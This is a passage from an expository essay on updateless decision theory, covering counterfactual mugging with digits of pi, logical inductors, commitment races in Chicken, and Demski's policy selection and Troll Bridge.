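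The informal version of the condition is therefore a little too strong as a guide to what the theory can handle. According to *Belief functions and decision theory*, a perfect predictor causes no trouble when the agent would make a bad situation worse to prevent it, but it does cause trouble when the agent would make a good situation worse to bring it about, because a false prediction can then keep the agent out of the good situation. Counterfactual mugging, XOR blackmail and the original Newcomb's problem are all pseudocausal.

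A later post, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, uses a simpler definition that applies to the problem itself. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π\* such that every other policy whose possible outcomes are all compatible with π\* is also optimal. By this definition, the empty-box problem is pseudocausal and the full-box problem still is not. The post also states a theorem that when an agent repeatedly faces a pseudocausal problem, the best result it can guarantee in its own model approaches the best result available in the problem.

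Errors by the predictor, which weakened Soares's answer, help here. If Omega sometimes fills the large box regardless of its prediction, the agent has some chance of seeing a full box and exposing a false prediction. If the reward for this is infinite, any chance is enough. In the later post, a contradiction earns only the best ordinary payoff, so the agent needs many rounds. If Omega fills the box by mistake 1% of the time, Murphy can maintain a false prediction for 100 rounds with probability 0.37 and for 500 rounds with probability below 0.01. The agent still has no reason to prefer UDT's policy in a single round, but that policy becomes the best over enough rounds.

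For a perfect predictor, Kosoy and Appel can add the noise themselves, either by having the agent occasionally do the opposite of what it intended, with Omega responding to the resulting act, or by assigning infinitesimal probabilities to situations that never occur. Kosoy considers both repairs "a little hacky", although learning agents often need some random exploration anyway. She also considers accepting pseudocausality as a fairness condition, so that failing the full-box problem wouldn't count against a theory. Most people agree that some fairness condition is necessary, since anyone can invent a predictor that pays a million dollars to agents that follow FDT, or to agents that don't, but Kosoy wasn't sure that pseudocausality was the right one.

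The condition offers little to a critic of UDT who wants a principled limit on concern for other branches, because it applies to situations that have probability zero *before* the agent observes anything. In counterfactual mugging, heads and tails each start with a probability of one half, so the infra-Bayesian agent pays. It would also take the bomb, because Bomb has the same structure as the empty-box problem.

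The results about learning support these verdicts less than they may seem to. An agent that plays counterfactual mugging a thousand times and always pays will win about $5 million and lose about $50,000, all in the actual branch. It can see that paying is worthwhile without caring about any other branch, but Nesov's agent plays only once. The results apply even less to Bomb. As Kosoy told Filan, guarantees in learning theory usually assume that the agent can't do itself irreversible harm, and an agent that takes the bomb has no later rounds in which to recover the loss.

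## Mathematically impossible branches and the limits of a finite agent

In a follow-up to his original post, Nesov replaced the coin, which could have landed heads, with a digit of pi, which is fixed by mathematics. Omega says it has worked out that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8, and it asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay when the digit was even.

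An agent that has never calculated the digit has no reason to think it even rather than odd. It gives each possibility a probability of one half, so paying is worth $4,950, as with the coin. But a laptop can calculate the digit in a moment. The agent then knows that the digit is even and would be even in every possible history of the universe, so paying is now worth −$100.

The teleportation charge looks strongest here, because there is nowhere for the agent to teleport to.

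### What Omega has to imagine

Nesov meant the case to counter the intuition that a coin could land either way but a mathematical truth could not be different. But to run the game, Omega has to predict what the agent would do if mathematics were different.

The 10,001st digit, for example, is 5. Since 5 is odd, Omega asks for nothing and has to decide whether to pay the agent. Suppose the agent's program calculates the digit and contains the instruction "if it is even, pay". If Omega runs the program unchanged, the calculation returns 5 and the program never reaches the instruction to pay. Nesov's Omega therefore replaces the result of the parity test with "even" and runs the rest of the program. The altered program pays, so Omega gives the agent $10,000. This involves no contradiction, because the altered program is a valid program that differs from the agent's.

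Dai asked whether the agent should also pay if Omega replaced the digit with the number 0, and how Omega would work out what happens if 0 is odd. Surgery is easy to picture when one function calculates a fact and the rest of the program uses its result, but a program that can count relies on the parity of 0 almost everywhere. Another reader asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone doing long multiplication would get 38, but a computer multiplying in binary never looks up 3 × 3, so it is hard to say where to make the change.

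Dai concluded that there is no objective answer to what a given program would do if an odd digit were even. The answer depends on where Omega cuts, and an agent that knew Omega's code would rewrite itself so that the cut favored it. But the question is well defined if Omega predicts what the agent would do on being *told* that the digit is even, because Omega can run the agent on that message.

If the agent can check the digit, the two kinds of Omega reward different policies. One policy is to pay only if the agent's own calculation contradicts Omega. When the digit is odd, the Omega that sends a false message simulates the agent. The simulated agent calculates the digit, realises that it must be inside a prediction, and pays, so the real agent collects $10,000. When the digit is even, the agent finds that the message is true and keeps its $100. The table gives the value of each policy to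 someone who doesn't yet know the digit.

| Policy | Omega only misreports the digit | Omega also alters the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Pay only if own calculation contradicts Omega | $5,000 | $0 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

An early LessWrong commenter made this argument in general terms, saying that an agent that updates on its own computation wins in either case. This is right if Omega only misreports, and a UDT agent would then choose the same policy, so the dispute is about the right-hand column.

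A reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objected that the right-hand column isn't well defined. Omega needs to know whether the agent would have paid after verifying that the digit was even. But if the digit is odd, verifying it would have shown that. One can suppose that the verification malfunctioned, but then the agent has to doubt its own mind.

Dai thought such doubt might be appropriate. An agent whose parity test returns "even" can't tell whether the digit is even or Omega has tampered with the test, so it should act as if it doesn't know. This argument extends the simulation reply to arithmetic, so it too works only if Omega predicts by running something that might be the agent.

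### Nobody to receive the money

Replies that claim the other branch is real are weakest when that branch is mathematically impossible. Even Tegmark's multiverse doesn't help, because the 10,000th digit of pi is 8 in every structure it contains.

Nesov pointed out that one can treat the digit's position as random, so that Omega's choice of 10,000 over 10,001 is like a coin toss. If Omega plays with many agents, each with a different digit, and all of them would pay, about half lose $100 and the rest gain $10,000. A proponent of paying might point to these winners, who are real and subject to the same mathematics as the losers. But this is ordinary counterfactual mugging with the choice of position as the coin, so it gives no reason to pay an Omega that was only ever going to ask about the 10,000th digit.

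Someone who reads the prior as a measure of care can still assign a weight of one half to the odd branch, since that reading doesn't require the branch to exist. But the UDT formula multiplies this weight by the utility of what happens in the branch, so the calculation also requires a description of what happens there. If the digit is odd and the rest of mathematics stays the same, the branch contains a contradiction, which implies both that Omega pays and that it doesn't. To get a figure of $10,000, the agent has to care about a description of the branch that stops before the contradiction appears.

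### Choosing a policy before doing the sum

Proponents have a better argument, which starts from the agent's earlier ignorance and doesn't depend on the impossible branch containing anything. In a problem that *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* credits to Dai, you can't yet calculate the millionth digit of pi, but you must now write a decision algorithm that will later have the resources to calculate it. If you think the digit is equally likely to be even or odd, you will probably want the algorithm to pay despite being shown a proof of the digit.

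The same conflict can arise between a stupid agent and the smart agent it builds. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* imagines a smart agent that finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1 and so refuses to pay, though its stupid creator would have wanted it to. The post suggests that the smart agent should act on a "logical prior" inherited from creators who couldn't calculate the digit, but should still calculate it if someone offers a direct bet on it.

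Suppose the bet is $100 at even odds. Guessing earns nothing on average, while calculating the digit first guarantees the $100. From the creator's point of view, the best agent calculates the digit, uses the result for the bet and disregards it when dealing with Omega. With one game of each kind, that agent earns $5,050 on average. An agent that uses the result for both choices earns $100 if Omega alters calculations as Nesov described.

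This makes the verdict depend on when the policy was chosen. If X is a decision theory, "Son of X" is what an agent following X would rewrite itself into if it could. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* points out that Son of X's commitments depend on what X endorses at the time of rewriting. An agent that rewrites itself a minute before calculating the digit will pay, while one that does so a minute afterwards will refuse. Both agents are stable from then on, so requiring stability doesn't determine how ignorant the chooser should be.

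### An agent that cannot help knowing

To choose a policy from an early state of reasoning, an agent needs some account of its beliefs in that state. Most attempts use logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. A logical inductor works like a market in which programs trade on mathematical sentences. The price of "the 10,000th digit is even" is its probability, and prices are set so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

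*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains why this suits a finite reasoner. The classic argument for obeying the laws of probability is that otherwise a bookmaker could offer you a set of bets that you would accept but that would be certain to lose you money. But a bookmaker who knows more mathematics than you do can always offer such bets. Logical induction requires only that nobody can do so easily.

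According to *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, Garrabrant saw two obstacles to building a decision theory on logical inductors, which were reasoning sanely about acts the agent doesn't take and finding a working notion of updatelessness about logic. In *Doubts about Updatelessness*, Appel argued that the second problem may have no solution.

Appel worked with a universal inductor, which receives no theorems. It can still learn mathematics by conditioning. If it conditions on a suitable series of sentences, it behaves like an ordinary inductor that has received those sentences as theorems. This appears to give an updateless agent exactly what it needs, a prior without theorems that it can return to.

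In Appel's test, an agent conditions on the opening binary digits of some mathematical constant and plays against Omega on a much later digit. If that digit is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. If it is 1, Omega pays the agent $2, provided the agent would have paid on a 0. An inductor that has run long enough and been given enough of the opening digits assigns a high probability to the later digit's true value. A policy of paying therefore looks worth about $2 when the digit is 1 and about −$1 when it is 0. The agent adopts the policy in the first case and gets the $2, and it refuses in the second and loses nothing.

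The agent has ranked its policies by its prior, as UDT requires, and has still acted on the true digit, because the prior already contained that digit and left no uncertainty about it.

Appel argues that the inductor's calculations are too varied for Omega to cleanly falsify them to fit a world where the digit was different. Some traders use well-known algorithms, others use algorithms that nobody has invented yet, and others work in encrypted form, estimate by random sampling, or check themselves for tampering. To deceive all of them, Omega would have to change the facts they rely on, then the facts behind those, until it had changed all of mathematics.

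Omega could instead alter only the calculations that it recognises. Appel imagines two inductors that both know the digit is 1. In the first, most of the wealth belongs to traders that calculate the digit in ways Omega doesn't recognise. This inductor still believes the digit is 1 after Omega's surgery, so Omega predicts that it will pay and rewards it. In the second, the rich traders use methods that Omega recognises. After the surgery, this inductor believes the digit is 0, so Omega predicts that it will refuse and pays it nothing. The two get different rewards only because they think in different ways. Appel considers such a problem unfair and compares it to being judged by what you would do if you believed that the moon was about to hit the earth.

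Appel argues that an agent in these problems is trying to control the computation that the predictor runs, and doesn't need to care about mathematically impossible worlds. This answers the teleportation objection for mathematical branches, but only by giving up the claim that those branches deserve any weight. The argument also applies most clearly to an inductor that has run for an arbitrarily long time, and a finite agent may meet Omega before it can calculate the digit.

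### Using what Omega leaves alone

Appel found a rule for how much an agent should learn before it chooses a policy. Suppose the mugging depends on a random bit, with the same $2 and $1 stakes. The agent may first look at a second bit, which matches the random bit 75% of the time.

An agent that always pays earns 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 on average. An agent that pays only when the second bit is 1 earns an average of 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25 in those cases and nothing otherwise, or $0.625 overall. Looking at the second bit is therefore worth 12.5 cents, provided that Omega leaves that bit unchanged when it imagines the first bit as 0. If Omega imagines the second bit as 0 too, the selective agent never wins the prize and loses 12.5 cents on average, so it would have done better to choose its policy without looking.

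Demski and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a biased coin. Omega asks for $10 on heads and pays $100 on tails. All biases are equally likely, and Omega shows the agent some practice tosses before the real one. If Omega asks what the agent would have done after the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. Nine heads in a row bring the probability to exactly 10/11, so after ten heads in a row the agent should refuse. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of which tosses it saw. UDT therefore updates on exactly the information that Omega's reasoning takes as given.

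In the case of the digit of pi, the rule requires an agent to use all the mathematics that Omega leaves alone and ignore whatever Omega changes. But Dai had argued that what Omega changes depends on the details of its code.

It is also unclear what counts as an observation. You can easily state what you observed when you read a thermometer, but an hour of thinking about pi shifts your beliefs in many small ways that no list of propositions captures. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's whole state of belief as its observation. But a logical inductor has probabilities for only finitely many sentences at any time, and a sentence describing all of those probabilities is longer than any of those sentences, so the inductor has no probability for it. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for such very long sentences, which solve this problem but leave others. Earlier, in 2023, Demski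 and Martín Soto wrote down conditions that make a version of UDT possible for a reasoner of this kind, though Demski says it was not a very good version.

### Learning and commitment

Soto took a more pessimistic lesson from that work. He argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that an agent faces a trade-off whenever it could learn something. Letting its acts depend on what it learns helps it respond to its circumstances, but it then gives up the strategic benefits of a commitment, such as Omega's $10,000. With the digit of pi, an agent can have both, because it can decide in advance to use the result for the bet and ignore it in the mugging. But an agent usually doesn't know beforehand which situations it will face or how each piece of knowledge will matter in them.

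Soto's main example is Chicken, in which two cars drive toward each other and each driver can dare or give way. Suppose each driver gets 50 if both give way and loses 200 if both dare and crash. If only one driver dares, that driver gets 100 and the other gets 0. A driver can commit to daring before learning anything, or can look first. A driver who looks first gives way to an opponent that has already committed to daring, and otherwise both give way. Let *q* be the driver's prior probability that the opponent has already committed.

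V(commit) = 100(1 − *q*) − 200*q* = 100 − 300*q*

V(look) = 50(1 − *q*)

| Prior *q* | Commit | Look |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 85 | 47.5 |
| 0.1 | 70 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | −50 | 25 |

A driver with *q* at 0.1 should commit immediately. If the other driver has the same prior, it will do so too, and each will lose 200 by following a policy it valued at +70. Thinking longer might have corrected their priors, but a driver that thinks about its opponent is already learning about it, and may end up giving way to an opponent that thought less. This is called the commitment races problem, and Demski has described it as a race to make the most uninformed decision.

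Yudkowsky objected that updatelessness has nothing to do with refusing to learn. On his view, an updateless agent responds to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it has no reason to avoid knowledge unless another, perverse agent would punish it for knowing.

Soto agreed with this description and said that his argument already assumed it. An updateless policy can depend on information, but the agent has to use its prior to decide when it should, and no rule for making that decision works for every prior. In the example, both drivers could have perfect information about each other as they crash. Their mistake was to decide in advance, because of a bad prior, that this information wouldn't affect what they did. Soto doesn't expect greater intelligence to solve this reliably, because the task gets harder as the opponents get smarter, just as getting better at Go makes it easier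 to beat a given human but not a copy of yourself.

A commenter proposed that agents should update on their own computations but not on their observations. Such an agent would pay when Omega tosses a coin. When Omega uses a digit of pi instead, the agent would refuse to pay if it had already calculated the digit, a loss the commenter was willing to accept. The agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and commitment races would end sensibly because neither side would gain by deciding early.

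Soto doubted that computation and observation are sharply distinct, and thought that other agents might not show the same restraint. The commenter found the distinction clear enough, since a designer can specify which channel brings in observations. But even if it is clear, the digit of pi is a problem for the proposal. An agent that learns the digit from Omega has made an observation, so it disregards what it heard and pays. If it then computes the digit itself, it refuses to pay, even though it has learned nothing new about the digit. It can foresee this change and would rather not do the computation, so in this case it does have a reason to avoid thinking.

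### Where the prior comes from

Agents that start with different priors tend to agree once they have seen enough evidence, so most Bayesians worry less about priors than one might expect. But an updateless agent keeps the weights it originally gave each branch, whatever it sees. Evidence therefore can't correct a bad weight when an act in one branch affects another.

Those weights have to come from a prior, and Demski and his colleagues call the prior of a reasoner that is still working out the mathematics "terrible". The early prices of a logical inductor can be almost anything, because the traders haven't had time to correct them. At Nesov's stakes, paying is again worthwhile only if the early probability of an odd digit is above about 1%. Paying would have an expected value of $102 for an inductor that started at 2%, and −$49.50 for one that started at 0.5%. Neither starting probability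 reflects any information about pi, yet it would determine whether the agent pays after proving that the digit is even.

In *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Demski suggested being more selective about updateless choices. Some, which he called all-upside, are an improvement however the probabilities turn out. Paying on both sides in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is one example. Others, which he called mixed-upside, accept a loss in one branch for a gain in another, as paying in counterfactual mugging does. When the real prior is unclear, all-upside choices have a much more objective claim to be good.

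This would give up UDT's most controversial verdict and keep many of the others. One reader replied that an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would accept an offer today to become an agent that pays in tomorrow's mugging, so the mixed-upside cases can't simply be dropped. That is true if the agent gets the offer before it learns the outcome, but it doesn't show that an agent should adopt an old prior afterwards, least of all an arbitrary one.

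### Instances with unequal computing power

UDT 1.1 avoids conflict between an agent's instances by having each compute the same best policy. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, assuming that its results depend only on how it behaves. The proof is short because a single calculation has already settled every act, including those of later instances that may be much more capable. Demski and colleagues don't consider settling everything in advance realistic, since a powerful agent has to do new thinking when it reaches a new situation.

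Demski and colleagues also prove a similar result for UDT 1.0, in which the agent chooses one act at a time without knowing what it will choose later. This is closer to how a finite agent works, but the agent still has to know how good its later choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that it is a strong assumption.

Nesov thinks the whole approach is wrong. He compares having all the instances compute one policy to securing cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma by making the players identical. Even in simple cases, the instances have different amounts of computing power, and their calculations diverge unless somebody tracks how much each has used. They may also be working on unrelated problems. He would prefer to give the instances a fixed definition of what they value and let them coordinate as unrelated agents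 would. A reader asked how he knew that unrelated agents could cooperate so generally. Nesov also said he was "utterly confused" about how to define such values.

Agent Simulates Predictor shows that computing power can be a handicap. It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The agent can simulate the predictor, find out whether the million is in the opaque box, and take both boxes. The predictor can't follow the agent's calculations in detail, but it can tell that an agent of this kind will take both, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent would do better if it chose its policy by a calculation simple enough for the predictor to follow. It can still know what the predictor did, as long as it doesn't use that knowledge to choose the policy.

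Wyeth's doubts about exact copies apply here too. He expects the logical connection between two complicated networks to weaken quickly if they aren't identical, and he knows of no practical application of any theory that evaluates whole policies. Two agents with different training and different amounts of time to think may lack even the weak connection that would justify paying Omega. An updateless agent that overestimates the connection will pay Omega and gain nothing, like the agent that danced for money.

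### Letting a weaker reasoner choose

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* uses the difference in computing power. An agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its early beliefs to choose a policy, which is a program that specifies what to do with later beliefs. The agent then runs the inductor for much longer and applies the policy to the results.

The early stage doesn't know the digit of pi, so it chooses to pay Omega, and the later stage pays even though it knows the digit. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the early stage chooses to take one box, and its calculation is short enough for the predictor to follow. The later stage can still use everything it learns for ordinary purposes, because the policy includes doing so.

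The method works only if somebody stops the early stage at the right moment. If the digit takes a minute to calculate, an agent that chooses its policy after ten seconds pays Omega, while one that chooses after two minutes refuses. Stopping after a hundredth of a second would cover more cases, but the early beliefs might then be nonsense. Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" because it offers no principle for choosing when to stop. A commenter pointed out that an agent that chooses too late may miss chances to cooperate, while one that chooses too early may hand control to beings that nobody else thinks exist.

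Policy selection also fails in a case called Troll Bridge. The agent sometimes acts at random to learn, and a troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses it in one of these experiments. An agent that starts out believing that crossing is dangerous will cross only as an experiment, and each explosion will confirm its belief. Demski sketched an argument, which he hadn't checked in detail, that even an agent with sensible early beliefs will eventually use Löb's theorem to prove that crossing is bad. It will then stop crossing except in experiments, and slowing the early stage only delays this.

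Soto thinks real agents resemble a modified version of policy selection in which the weak reasoner keeps learning, but more slowly than the strong one. If the weak reasoner favors paying Omega, the agent will pay for a long time, but the weak reasoner may eventually change its mind. This agent is not fully updateless, and its actions at different times can still conflict. Soto suspects that any problem this arrangement can't solve has no solution, because an agent can't get the full benefit of both updating and not updating.

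*Open-minded updatelessness* is a proposal for an agent that discovers a possibility it had never considered. The agent asks what prior it would have wanted if it had thought of the possibility at the outset, then follows the policy that is best under that prior. Ordinary observations still don't change the prior. In Chicken, a driver with *q* at 0.1 might realise that its opponent is probably reasoning just as it is, and raise *q* to 0.5. It would then look before it acted. But it wouldn't revise *q* merely because it saw that this opponent had committed itself.

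Soto argues that this does not remove the trade-off, because the agent still needs a prior to judge which commitments are safe. A defender of the proposal answered that if the agent knows of specific dangers in remaining open-minded, such as other agents that would punish it, it can include them in its revised prior, which may lead it to stop. If it knows of none, the defender argued, assuming that open-mindedness does more harm than good would be arbitrary.

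The proposal helps an agent whose prior left out a possibility, but the agent facing Omega over a digit of pi had always allowed that the digit might be odd or even. Proving that it is even therefore reveals no possibility the agent had overlooked. If the proof counts as ordinary learning, the agent keeps its early probability of one half and hands over the $100.
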